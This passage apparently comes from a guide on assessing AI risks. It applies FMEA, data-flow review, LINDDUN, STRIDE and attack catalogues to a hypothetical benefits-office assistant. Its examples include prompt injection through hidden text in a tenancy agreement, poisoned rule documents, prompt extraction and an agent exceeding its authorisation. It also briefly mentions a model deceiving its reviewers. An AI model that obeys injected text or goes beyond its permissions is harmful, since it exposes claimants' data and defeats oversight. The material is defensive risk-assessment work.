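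The method also suits systems that work for most people but fail for some. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed FMEA as part of an internal audit, in which a company's own staff examine a system before launch. At the time, they knew of nobody who had used it to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI. In their proposal, auditors begin the FMEA while mapping the system, use it to choose which tests to run and update it with the results. One of their hypothetical examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It would fail more often for autistic people and for customers from cultures with different norms about smiling. A high average accuracy could conceal this, but a team that has written down what the booth is meant to do can ask which customers it works for.

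An occurrence rating can hide uneven performance in the same way. The translation error affects one claim in 1,000 overall, which gives a rating of 4. Among claims with a medical report in another language, it affects one in ten, which gives a rating of 10 and raises the RPN from 288 to 720. The team should rate occurrence for the worst-affected group as well as for all claimants.

### FMEA for agents

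Agents can fail in ways that older forms do not cover, because they choose their own actions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a version called AI-FMEA, which looks for failures at four levels:

| Level | What fails | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The model, its data or a tool | The assistant misreads a payslip |
| Operational loop | The cycle in which the agent observes, decides and acts | After a time-out, the assistant sends the same letter six times |
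| Conduct | The agent's respect for its authorisation | The assistant opens a landlord's record to check an address |
| Network and governance | Cooperation between agents, or the organisation around them | The office and the software company each assume that the other reads the error log |

For each failure mode, Pan and colleagues list typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and controls. Unsafe actions, for example, can result from ambiguous instructions or excessive permissions. Attempts to make destructive tool calls are a warning sign, and the controls include a separate check before each action and a way to reverse it. Their summary table has no numerical ratings, but the signals are arguably more useful than a detection rating because the office can check whether its log would contain them. Their three case studies illustrate statistical models of failure, and none tests whether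 AI-FMEA helps a team find more failure modes.

They also mention experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. So an office that uses a second copy of the assistant to check the first should not give itself a much better detection rating.

Agent failures are particularly difficult to score because few agents have a long failure history. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes a table of agent failures with severity ratings, and states that the ratings are the authors' own judgements. They reflect how widely the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and how easily someone could detect the failure in time. A team that multiplied such a rating by a separate detection score would count detection twice.

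For more speculative failures, the ratings contain almost no information. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns during training to deceive its human reviewers, and rates its occurrence as "low but non-zero", which could describe almost any disaster. The row still records a cause and an effect that somebody could investigate.

FMEA can also help staff sort failures once an agent is running. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tried this on an early-stage system for checking company accounts. The system ran 220 times on 120 artificial sets of documents, 100 of which also had a version with a planted error. Automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings. Simple rules sent the 243 findings labelled "critical" to people and left the other 10,210 to automated tracking, which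 cut the number people had to read 43-fold.

The reduction largely reflects labels that the researchers had chosen, because the rules used severity alone, without occurrence or exposure, and each monitor came with a suggested severity. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from a quirk of the simulation, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. The monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because the system treated every document as an invoice and the resulting noise hid everything else.

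Ten thousand of the findings pointed to that defect, but each was labelled "marginal", so the rules sent them all to automated tracking. Boston and colleagues treat diagnosing such defects as the main benefit of early monitoring, and the number of findings did reveal this one. An office that sorts its own log this way should therefore check how often each minor failure occurs, as well as reading the severe ones.

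### Interactions and determined attackers

An FMEA lists each failure in its own row, so it can miss harms caused by two failures together. Suppose that claimants have fourteen days to appeal, counted from the date on the letter. The assistant overstates a cleaner's income, the caseworker signs the refusal, and the email tool then fails over a holiday and delivers the letter ten days late. The cleaner has four days left to find help and may lose the right to appeal. Neither row includes this harm, because the office rated the late letter as a minor nuisance and rated the refusal on the assumption that an appeal would correct it. A team could examine failures in pairs, but fifty failure modes make 1,225 pairs, not counting groups of three.

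Sometimes no single part appears to fail. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The search tool found a genuine document, the model reported its contents and the technician followed written instructions. According to Younus and colleagues, FMEA tends to overlook interactions between components and risks at the boundaries between specialists' areas. Adding rows for the handovers between steps helps a little. For example, a row for "the procedure reaches the technician with its date" would have a fair chance of exposing the problem.

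Attackers create a different problem, because occurrence ratings suit failures that happen by chance. Mercolli and colleagues gave their fragile model an occurrence rating of only 3 because they did not expect anyone to tamper with the scans. But they also showed that a barely visible change to a scan, calculated from the model's own parameters, clearly spoiled its outline of a patient's liver. Someone who knew how to make such a change could do it repeatedly, and the past failure rate would not predict how often.

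A team can list an attack as a cause of a failure mode, but the five prompts do little to help the team think of attacks. When the assistant obeys the hidden text in a landlord's tenancy agreement, the reading step still performs its listed function of reading the whole document, and the email tool still performs its function of delivering a message to the address it receives. The team might still write "the file goes to the wrong address" under "unintended", but attribute it to a typing error and give that cause an occurrence rating of 2.

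## Data-flow review

In a *data-flow review*, an assessor follows one kind of data at a time, from where it enters the system to everyone who can receive it, and asks at each step whether the recipient should have it. Suppose an assistant emails a landlord to confirm a tenant's address and mentions the tenant's illness in the same email. An assessor following medical data will notice the email because the landlord is on the list of recipients. A team doing an FMEA may miss it because they ask whether each step does its job, and the assistant did confirm the address.

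### Following one kind of data

The assessor works from the data-flow diagram and the list of data in the system description:

1. *Choose a category of data.* "Medical reports" is better than "personal data", because a recipient may need one kind of personal data and not another.
2. *Find every source.* A diagnosis can arrive in an attachment, in the text of an email or from an old case record.
3. *Follow each flow to every sink*, the points where an outside party can see the data. On the way, the assessor notes each place that keeps a copy and who can read it.
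4. *Ask five questions at each flow.* What exactly passes? Who receives it? For what purpose? How long do they keep it? Would less do?

For medical reports, part of the benefits office's review could look like this:

| Flow | What passes | Recipient and purpose | Kept for | Would less do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sender to mailbox | The whole report | Office staff, to decide on a disability supplement | No limit | Yes. A doctor's certificate would be enough for most claims |
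| 9, read and draft to model provider | The whole report, with name and address | Model provider, to produce the draft | Thirty days, or longer if the provider uses it to improve its model | Yes. The software could remove the name and address first |
| 6, draft to caseworker | A two-line summary | Caseworker, to decide the claim | Seven years, with the case record | No. The caseworker may need more |
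| 11, all processes to log | Several copies of the whole report | IT staff, to investigate errors | No limit | Yes. A case number and an error message would usually do |
| 8, send to recipient | The decision and the reason for it | Claimant, to explain the decision | As long as the claimant likes | Yes. The letter can say that the claimant qualifies without naming the illness |

A retention period of "no limit" usually means that nobody has decided how long to keep the data. As with the tools' permissions, the assessor should take retention periods from contracts and account settings. If nobody can say what a flow is for, the assessor has probably found a harm scenario, or at least a flow that the office can remove.

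The questions follow two principles of data protection law, purpose limitation and data minimisation. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, summarise them as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. Their survey of research on agents also shows why a review needs to cover more than the letters that leave the office. Before it answers, an agent queries databases, retrieves records, sends requests to tools and writes notes to itself, and each of these steps can expose data to somebody who never sees the answer. Even an error message can reveal that the office keeps a record of suspected fraud, if it names a database column called "suspected fraud".

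### The data's life cycle

A review that begins when the first application arrives will miss data that people used earlier, to build and test the system. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, commissioned a report that divides the life of an AI system into eight phases. The report, by Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, gives the author's views and not the Board's official position. Its phases suggest these questions for the benefits office:

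| Phase | Data involved | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Inception and design | None yet | Does the assistant need medical reports at all? |
| Data preparation | Text that the model provider collected for training | Did it include personal details, and did the provider have a right to use them? |
| Model training | The same text | Could the model repeat details that it memorised? |
| Verification and validation | Old applications that serve as test cases | Would invented applications do? |
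| Deployment | New applications and case records | Who receives each document? |
| Operation and monitoring | The log | Who can read it, and for how long? |
| Re-evaluation and updates | Past drafts and caseworkers' corrections | Does anyone use claimants' data to improve the product? |
| Retirement | Everything still in the mailbox, the log and the provider's systems | Who deletes the copies, and who checks? |

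The way the office obtains the model determines how many of these questions it can answer itself. Barberá distinguishes three service models. With a *model as a service*, the provider runs the model on its own servers and customers send it text. With an *off-the-shelf* model, an organisation builds its own system around a finished model, on its own computers or a cloud host's. The text need not go back to the original developer, but the organisation usually still does not know what was in the training data. With a *self-developed* model, one organisation controls every phase and is responsible for all of them. Agents add more data flows to any of the three, since each tool an agent uses may belong to another company.

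The benefits office uses a model as a service, so the provider has some of the information the review needs. The office should at least ask about the training data, because a model can harm people who never applied for benefits. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025) describes the case of a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials. A chatbot stated that the journalist had committed the crimes, apparently because the journalist's name appeared so often in articles about them. An assistant built on such a model could add a false detail to a claimant's draft even if the office handled every document correctly.

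*Prompts*, the texts the software sends to the model, are the office's largest outward flow. They contain the instructions, the documents and the case record. Suppose the provider's standard contract lets it keep prompts to improve its products. A claimant withdraws an application and asks the office to delete a psychiatric report. The office deletes it from the mailbox and the case record and confirms this in writing, but the provider still has a copy. Two years later, a break-in at the provider exposes the report. If the provider has also trained a model on the report, deleting the copy would not be enough, because nobody can reliably remove one document's influence from a trained model.

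Responsibility for that copy depends on what the provider does with it. Under EU law, a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* follows the controller's instructions. A provider that only answers prompts on the office's instructions can be a processor. If it keeps the prompts for its own purposes, it becomes a controller too. Barberá considers this the usual situation when providers own the model and its training data. An assessor who finds the word "processor" in the contract should also check the clause on product improvement.

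*Retrieved records* can bring in too much data. The lookup tool returns the whole case record even when the assistant needs only an address, and any of that data can appear in a later email. Barberá also warns that a tool request may include unnecessary personal data if nobody filters it.

*Memory* would carry the problem from one case to the next. The assistant has no memory so far, but suppliers add it to make a product more convenient. According to Barberá and Popa-Fabre, the stored history may also help the supplier develop its product. If the assistant noted that "the tenant at 12 Mill Lane has moved to a women's shelter", it could repeat this in a letter to a former partner who still lives there. Lahjouji and Colaco write that none of the controls they surveyed meets the duty to delete or revoke data already written to an agent's memory.

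*Logs* are easy to overlook because people can start using them for a new purpose without changing the software. The office keeps its log to investigate errors. A year later, its fraud team asks for a copy and searches the old emails for claimants who mention a partner but applied as single. One claimant had written that an ex-partner was staying for a month to help with a new baby. The team suspends the payment, and the family has no income for six weeks while it proves that the visitor has left. The data never leaves the office, and flow 11 looks the same as before. The assessor can find this scenario only by asking what the log is for and who could obtain it for another purpose.

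Few organisations seem to do this systematically. Barberá and Popa-Fabre interviewed technology companies, auditors, regulators and users of language models. They found fragmented procedures and little formal assessment of privacy, but they did not measure how common these problems were.

### LINDDUN

The five questions can miss a privacy harm if the assessor does not know what one looks like. LINDDUN, a privacy threat modelling method from KU Leuven in Belgium, provides a checklist of seven threat types:

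| Threat type | Meaning | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting pieces of data to learn more about someone | The log connects a claimant's housing application with an earlier claim for sick pay |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | The office removes names from a report for researchers, but a rare illness and a village name identify the patient |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to prove that someone said or did something | A claimant mentions a drinking problem by mistake and cannot deny it later |
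| Detecting | Working out that someone is involved, without seeing the data | The assistant tells an employer that it "cannot discuss this claim", which reveals that there is a claim |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, using or sharing too much | The landlord receives the tenant's diagnosis |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information or control | Claimants do not know that a model provider receives their medical reports |
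| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | The office has no retention limit for the log |

The third type may surprise security specialists, because STRIDE, a checklist for security threats, lists the opposite problem, where someone can deny an action. But a record that protects the office in a dispute can hurt the person it describes.

In LINDDUN PRO, one of the more detailed versions of the method, the assessor considers all seven threat types for each interaction in the diagram. The office's twelve flows would need up to 84 checks, though many take only seconds. Each type has a tree of more specific causes, called *threat characteristics*, which help the assessor get from a word such as "linking" to something that could happen in the system.

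In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) extended the trees to generative AI. The first of their two starting points was a review of about sixty research papers, from which they sorted leaks into six patterns by what leaks and who receives it. About 45% of the papers concerned what a user can learn from a system's outputs, and only 13% concerned what an agent passes to outside systems. An assessor relying only on the research literature could therefore spend too little time on an agent's tools.

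Second, three researchers applied ordinary LINDDUN to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and company policy. They found 127 threats, which two industry practitioners reviewed. The researchers then extended the method to cover the gaps they had noticed. They tested the extended version on a more complex system, a personal assistant made of several agents that can book travel, order food and write messages, and found 98 threats. This second case required no new threat characteristics but added 36 examples. The finished collection has 100.

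The extension adds nine threat characteristics. Two concern compliance with the AI Act and with AI standards, and one covers intermediate data inside a model, from which an outsider may be able to reconstruct the original text. Four concern how hard it is for people to see, correct or erase data that a model has absorbed or invented. The remaining two are *fabrication*, in which a model invents personal data that readers take as true, and *interference with personal decision making*. As an example of the second, Liao and colleagues imagine the company chatbot telling an employee that a holiday is approved and later denying that it said so.

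Fabricated data is particularly hard to handle in a data-flow review because it has no source to trace. If the assistant invents a second job for a claimant, the assessor will find no such job in the mailbox or the case records. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual right to correct or erase data helps little here, because there may be no stored record to change and the model could make a similar statement again. The assessor can add "the model itself" as a source for every category of data and ask who would notice an invented entry.

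Only 9 of the 98 threats in the agent case came from the new characteristics, so an assessor who knows ordinary LINDDUN should find most of what the extension covers. This proportion may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers left out interactions they had already analysed for the chatbot. The totals also depend on how finely the analysts divided the threats. Everyone who applied the extension was involved in the project, and Liao and colleagues did not compare them with a group using the older version. The results show that the extension can organise a long list of threats, but not that a new user would find more threats with it than with the older version.

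LINDDUN also stops at identifying threats. Bellemans and colleagues argue that existing guidance on choosing remedies doesn't cover the new characteristics, and that the choice depends on whether an organisation controls the training data, the model or only the prompts. The benefits office can't retrain the provider's model, but it can put less information into prompts and limit what the email tool can send.

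### Testing an agent from source to sink

A diagram shows where data could go, but a tester has to run the agent to find out what it actually sends. The tester picks a *source* (a tool that brings data into the agent's working context) and a *sink* (a tool that makes data visible to an outside party), then gives the agent an ordinary task that needs both. Finally, the tester compares what the agent sent with what it should have sent.

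Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The file tool returns the whole transaction record, and the agent forwards the credit card number and its security code as well. There is no attacker, and the auditor does receive the requested information. They call the extra data *over-exposed* and define it like this:

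over-exposed = (sent ∖ (intended ∪ needed)) ∩ retrieved

The tester takes the data that was sent and removes everything the user meant to send or the task needed. Any remaining data that came from the source is over-exposed. Invented data does not come from the source, so this kind of test would miss fabrication.

Suppose that a landlord asks the benefits office to confirm a tenant's details, and a caseworker tells the assistant to reply with the tenant's name and address:

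| Item in the case record | Intended | Needed | Sent | Over-exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Address | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tenancy reference | No | Yes, so that the landlord can match the reply | Yes | No |
| Monthly income | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosis of epilepsy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bank account | No | No | No | No |

The email goes out through flow 12 without anyone's approval. The landlord decides that a tenant with epilepsy and a low income is a risk and does not renew the lease. The office cannot undo this by asking the landlord to delete the email.

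The formula is weak for an impact assessment because it depends on what the *user* intended, and the user is the caseworker. If the caseworker had asked the assistant to send the whole record, nothing would count as over-exposed, although the tenant would suffer the same harm. The office should therefore treat an item as intended only if the caseworker also has the right to disclose it to that recipient.

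### How AgentRaft works

An agent with dozens of tools has too many combinations to try by hand. Lin and colleagues built a program, AgentRaft, that does the work in four stages:

1. It finds pairs of tools where the output of one could be the input of the other. It compares their data types first, and then a language model removes pairs that make no sense. Joining the pairs gives chains that lead from a source to a sink.
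2. For each chain, it marks some fields of an invented document as the ones that the user wants to share. A language model then writes five natural-sounding requests for them.
3. It runs the agent and records what each tool received. A language model looks for source data that the agent has reworded, such as "health reasons" for a diagnosis.
4. Three language models vote on each extra field. A field counts as needed only if leaving it out would prevent the agent from fulfilling the request.

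Lin and colleagues first tried this on four agents they had built, with tools modelled on popular real ones. AgentRaft tested 474 chains and flagged over-exposure in 319. People checked these results and confirmed 295 (92.48%).

To measure speed, Lin and colleagues used the 76 confirmed chains from one agent, an office assistant. AgentRaft found 75 of them (98.68%) with 150 requests. A language model writing requests without the map of tools found fewer than 20% with 300 requests. This is good evidence that testers should plan their requests around chains of tools, but much weaker evidence that AgentRaft finds nearly every problem, because AgentRaft had already reported all 76 chains and the total would exclude any chain it always misses. Lin and colleagues do not give an overall detection rate, since nobody has a complete list of the affected chains. They compared AgentRaft's map with one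 made by people and found that AgentRaft's lacked 67 of 720 valid connections.

They then tested five existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. Over-exposure occurred in 759 (32.48%) of the 2,337 chains that the agents completed at least once. Claude Code sent unneeded data in 11.67% of the runs that completed the intended chain, compared with 33.60% for Codex. Over-exposure affected 46.94% of chains in tasks involving social platforms, compared with 9.75% in data analysis.

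All five agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of their usual models, so the differences between them come from the software around the model, such as how much of a retrieved document that software passes on. This supports examining the whole product, but the percentages do not describe Claude Code or Codex as customers use them. They also do not describe everyday work, because AgentRaft designed every request to move data from a source to a sink, and one bad run in five was enough for a chain to count.

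Using language models as judges adds some uncertainty. On a sample that people had labelled, the three models together missed 11 of 629 over-exposed fields and wrongly flagged 16 of 332 necessary ones. That is accurate enough for screening, and better than any one of the models alone in the office scenario. However, people confirmed each report only for the four purpose-built agents. If the five existing agents had the same share of false alarms, about 57 of their 759 reports would be wrong. Voting also does not protect against errors the models share. If two of them classify a tenant's income as something landlords normally need to know, the majority vote will approve the disclosure.

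The benefits office can run a small version without AgentRaft. It would invent a claimant with an unusual diagnosis and income, write twenty ordinary requests that use both the lookup and email tools, and redirect every outgoing email to a test mailbox. A caseworker, who would know better than a language model what a landlord needs, could read the emails in an hour.

### Instructions to protect privacy

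An obvious remedy is to tell the assistant not to share more than it must. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, tested this with twenty everyday requests that contained personal information, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Each model handled every request twice, once with a standard instruction to be helpful and once with explicit instructions and examples on minimising sensitive data. Li and Xu then counted the tool calls that contained at least one unnecessary sensitive item:

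| Model | Standard instruction | Privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

The models often sent a tool a detail because it was in the user's request, even though the tool did not need it. A weather service that needed only a city received a clinic's street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm". When a user wanted to ask a manager for a day off, all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks in the email.

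The figures are weak evidence of how often agents overshare in general, because Li and Xu used only twenty tasks and chose ones that contained personal details. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Whether a detail is "unnecessary" is also a matter of judgement. In five of the tasks, including a search for a sexual health clinic and directions from home to a rehabilitation centre, no instruction stopped the oversharing. In such tasks, the sensitive detail is almost the request itself. Still, the results are a good reason to test an instruction to protect privacy before accepting it as a safeguard.

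Li and Xu's remedy is a program that edits each of the agent's requests before it reaches a tool. It can delete an optional field, replace an address with a city, insert a harmless substitute or shorten a value such as a postcode. On 307 tool calls from three models, the program lowered Li and Xu's privacy-risk score by 81.2% to 92.0%. The score combines how sensitive each item is, how trustworthy the recipient is and whether the tool needs the item, using weights they chose. It counts only items the program detects, and the basic version detected fewer than half of direct identifiers such as phone numbers.

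Removing data can also break the task. In a separate trial, 16 of 20 edited tasks still gave an equivalent result. The other four were map searches from which the program had removed the address. The benefits office could make a more serious mistake if it removed medical details from prompts and the assistant then failed to mention a disability to the caseworker. Each "yes" in the "Would less do?" column therefore needs a check that the decision would still be right with less data.

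### Harms that a data-flow review misses

The payslip scenario would pass a data-flow review even though the refusal is wrong, because every recipient is entitled to what they receive. The office needs the cleaner's payslips, the caseworker needs the monthly income and the cleaner needs the letter. EU law also requires personal data to be accurate, so an assessor might record the €1,820 figure as inaccurate, but none of the five questions would lead anyone to recalculate it.

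Two disclosures can also cause harm together when each is acceptable alone. If the office tells a landlord that a tenant's rent will arrive on the 5th of each month, and its website says that claimants with a disability supplement are paid on the 5th, the landlord can infer the disability. Lahjouji and Colaco call this *compositional leakage* and consider it one of the two risks that existing controls cover least. An assessor who examines one flow at a time will probably miss it. It helps to list everything that a single recipient gets, from all flows and public sources, and ask what that person could work out.

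The five questions are also poorly suited to finding deliberate theft, because they concern a flow's intended recipients. Theft is a matter for threat modelling.

An assessor also cannot review a flow that is missing from the diagram. A caseworker who has four minutes for a draft and cannot read a medical report in another language may paste it into a free translation website. The report then goes to a company that has no contract with the office, and the assistant's log does not record the transfer. Bellemans and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 10% of the prompts employees send to generative AI systems contain confidential data. The assessor is more likely to discover such flows by sitting with caseworkers for a morning than by studying the diagram, especially if the caseworkers know they will not get into trouble for showing how they really work.

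## Threat modelling

In *threat modelling*, a team uses a system's design to work out who might attack or misuse it, what those people want and how they could succeed. This covers deliberate theft, which a data-flow review tends to miss.

Threat modelling can mean either of two tasks. One is finding ways someone could attack the system. For example, a landlord might hide text in a tenancy agreement that makes the benefits office's assistant email out a tenant's file. The other is finding ways someone could use the system to harm somebody else. A caseworker might ask the assistant for a former partner's new address, and it could find the address with every part working as designed.

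Writers on threat modelling often consider only one of the two tasks. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 publications on attacks against systems built on language models and defences against those attacks, but deliberately excludes the consequences of misuse. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* instead uses cyber criminals and terrorist organisations that misuse AI as its examples. An office that asks its supplier for "the threat model" should therefore ask which task it covers.

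### Assets and attackers

To model attacks on a system, the team first lists the *assets*, the things worth protecting. The benefits office's assets are claimants' data, benefit money, correct decisions, its ability to keep working and the city's name on its letters. Correct decisions are easy to leave out because nobody can steal them, but claimants may suffer most when somebody corrupts them.

The team then lists the people who might want to damage or take these assets:

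| Attacker | What they want | What they can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | A reason to end a tenancy | Write documents that a tenant will upload |
| Former partner | A claimant's new address | Email the office in the claimant's name |
| Fraud group | Payments in other people's names | Send thousands of applications and learn from the replies |
| Caseworker | Information about someone they know | Use the lookup tool and approve letters |
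| Employee of the model provider | Data to sell | Read the documents that the office sends to the provider |

The last column is the most useful because it shows where each attack could start. It also keeps insiders on the list, even though teams may be reluctant to suspect their colleagues.

The team also has to write down its assumptions, because it will discard any threat they rule out. If it assumes that the email tool sends only approved letters, it will wrongly dismiss the landlord's attack as impossible.

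### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six security threats that Microsoft developed for its own products:

| Threat | Meaning | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or program | A former partner writes in a claimant's name and asks for a copy of the latest letter, which shows the new address |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone lowers the income limit in a document that the assistant consults |
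| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | A caseworker denies approving a refusal, and the log shows only that the assistant sent it |
| Information disclosure | Obtaining data one has no right to see | The landlord receives the tenant's file |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Someone sends thousands of 500-page attachments, and genuine claims have to wait |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | By hiding text in a document, a stranger gets to send email in the city's name |

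The team applies the checklist to the data-flow diagram. As Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, only some of the six threats apply to each type of element. For the benefits office, this gives 77 combinations:

| Element type | Threats to consider | Elements at the office | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 4 | 8 |
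| Process | All six | 4 | 24 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 | 9 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 12 | 36 |

For each combination, the team consults a *threat tree*, which lists more specific ways the threat could occur, and writes up those that would work in the system. This version is called STRIDE per element. In a variant, STRIDE per interaction, the team goes through the exchanges between elements instead. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared the two on a home monitoring system.

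Microsoft's guidance allows teams to save time by treating similar elements as one, but this is risky for agents. Flow 12, which lets the assistant email anything to anyone, looks on the diagram much like the harmless request to look up a record. A team that merged the two would miss the most dangerous flow in the system.

STRIDE is older than language models and has no category for prompt injection. The landlord's attack begins as tampering and ends as information disclosure. Zhang and colleagues used STRIDE to examine the code of an agent program and divided tampering into two kinds. In the first, untrusted text gets into the model's instructions. In the second, untrusted data determines what a tool does, and looking for the first kind would not reveal it. The landlord's attack involves both, because the assistant treats the hidden text as an instruction and the email tool then accepts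 the landlord's address.

Zhang and colleagues left out repudiation because they were studying weaknesses in code, and repudiation concerns the reliability of logs. An impact assessment should keep it, because a claimant who appeals needs to know who decided the claim and on what evidence.

### What STRIDE analysts overlook

Scandariato and colleagues measured how much analysts find. They taught STRIDE to master's students in computer science and asked ten teams, 41 students in all, to analyse a system for publishing newspapers online. Two experts then checked every threat that the teams reported and counted the ones they had missed:

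| | Average per team | Team that found most | Team that found fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 53 | 8 |
| Missed threats | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 | 15 | 7 |

On average, the teams found about 35% of the threats. About 81% of the threats they reported were correct, so their main weakness was missing threats. They took 33 minutes per correct threat, not counting write-up time. Teams that spent longer did not find significantly more.

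The most successful team drew the smallest diagram, with 7 elements, while the largest had 26. With only ten teams this could be chance, especially since diagram size did not correlate with the number of correct threats overall. The team's result still shows that near-complete coverage of the checklist is possible.

The experts counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in STRIDE's own threat trees, applied to the system and was absent from the team's report. The students therefore overlooked threats listed in trees they had in front of them. Threats outside the trees did not count, so the students probably found less than 35% of *all* threats. Scandariato and colleagues note that the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most.

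### Catalogues of attacks on AI

Two newer catalogues cover attacks missing from STRIDE's threat trees. The first is ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. It groups attacks by *tactic*, which is the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as getting access or stealing data. It then lists *techniques* for achieving each aim. The September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The catalogue is growing quickly, and MITRE (2026) credits a single project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and wider coverage of agents.

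ATLAS also records how much evidence there is for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. This helps a team decide whether to spend time on an unusual attack, although an attack that has worked only in a laboratory this year may be common next year.

A team can check whether each technique would work on its system. It can also use the techniques to describe a whole attack. MITRE (2026) did this for attacks on the agent program OpenClaw by arranging the techniques in order and looking for *choke points*, steps that attackers rely on. Blocking one choke point can stop several attacks.

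The second catalogue is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, from OWASP, an open community of security practitioners. A team can discuss all ten of its broad categories in one meeting. At the benefits office, the category "data and model poisoning" might lead someone to ask what the assistant reads besides applications.

Suppose the office has just added a folder of benefit rules for the assistant to consult. An employee with access to the folder changes the income limit from €1,400 to €1,040. The assistant then recommends refusing every claimant whose income falls between the two figures, and a caseworker who checks the quoted rule finds that it matches the folder. A poisoned reference document can affect hundreds of claims before anyone notices, while a malicious attachment usually affects only one. The folder is missing from the data-flow diagram, so the team has to add it as a fourth data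 store and go through STRIDE's questions for it.

### Three methods on one company's system

In a July 2026 study, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested how well AI-specific methods cover the OWASP list. They found eight published methods in 337 search results and applied three to the small company's market-report system. The system has 10 processes and 27 data flows, and they concentrated on the four processes that use generative AI and the flows in and out of them.

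The *AI-as-a-Service framework* provides STRIDE-based lists of threats to data, models, processes and their environment. *ADMIn* starts from attacks on the training data, the model and its inputs. *ThreatFinderAI* is a software tool that has special symbols for prompts and models and draws on ATLAS and another OWASP catalogue.

The right-hand column shows which of them found threats in each OWASP category:

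| OWASP category | What it could mean at the benefits office | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The assistant obeys text hidden in a tenancy agreement | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | A letter quotes another claimant's record | All three |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | A software library in the assistant contains malicious code | None |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone plants a false income limit in the rules folder | All three |
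| Improper output handling | The software passes the model's reply to a tool without checking it | None |
| Excessive agency | The assistant can open every record and email any address, although its work requires neither | None |
| System prompt leakage | A sender gets the assistant to reveal its instructions, including what makes it flag a claim | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker manipulates the index that the assistant uses to search documents | Not applicable |
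| Misinformation | The assistant invents a second job and the caseworker believes it | None |
| Unbounded consumption | Huge attachments use up the office's budget for the model | All three |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four each. All three together still covered only four, so combining them would not have helped. In the hospital FMEA experiment, by contrast, two separate teams found many different failures. The teams' members had different experience, whereas the three methods seem to be based on much the same idea of what an attack on AI looks like. An office that wants a second opinion may therefore benefit more from adding another person than from adding another method.

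For the benefits office, the most serious omission would be excessive agency. The team would have learned from two of the methods that the assistant might obey a landlord's hidden text, but none of them would have identified the permission that allows this to cause a leak. Misinformation would also matter to an impact assessment, although some security specialists would not consider it a security problem.

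The result is limited because it covers only one system and depends on the researchers' judgement about which OWASP category each threat belonged to. They assigned no category in unclear cases, so a more generous reading might have raised the totals. An experienced analyst using the same methods might also notice an excessive permission without any prompting.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven questions, including effort and the ability to find AI-specific threats. All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people and technology interact. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and doubted that the team would have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services. Developers asked for templates, a short training session and a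 link to their task-tracking software. They had not applied the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions of how useful the methods might be.

### An attack tree for the benefits office

An *attack tree* shows how an attacker could combine threats, which a list of threats does not. It starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. Some branches are alternatives, any of which is enough (OR), and others are steps that must all succeed (AND). An attack tree resembles the fault tree used with FMEA, except that an attacker chooses the steps.

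Suppose the goal is to get a tenant's file out of the office within the next year. The team finds three routes:

| Route (OR) | Steps (AND) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A malicious attachment arrives (0.9), the assistant obeys it (0.3) and the email tool sends records outside (0.8) | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.22 |
| Password | A thief logs in as a caseworker | 0.05 |
| Log | An IT employee copies the log and sells it | 0.02 |

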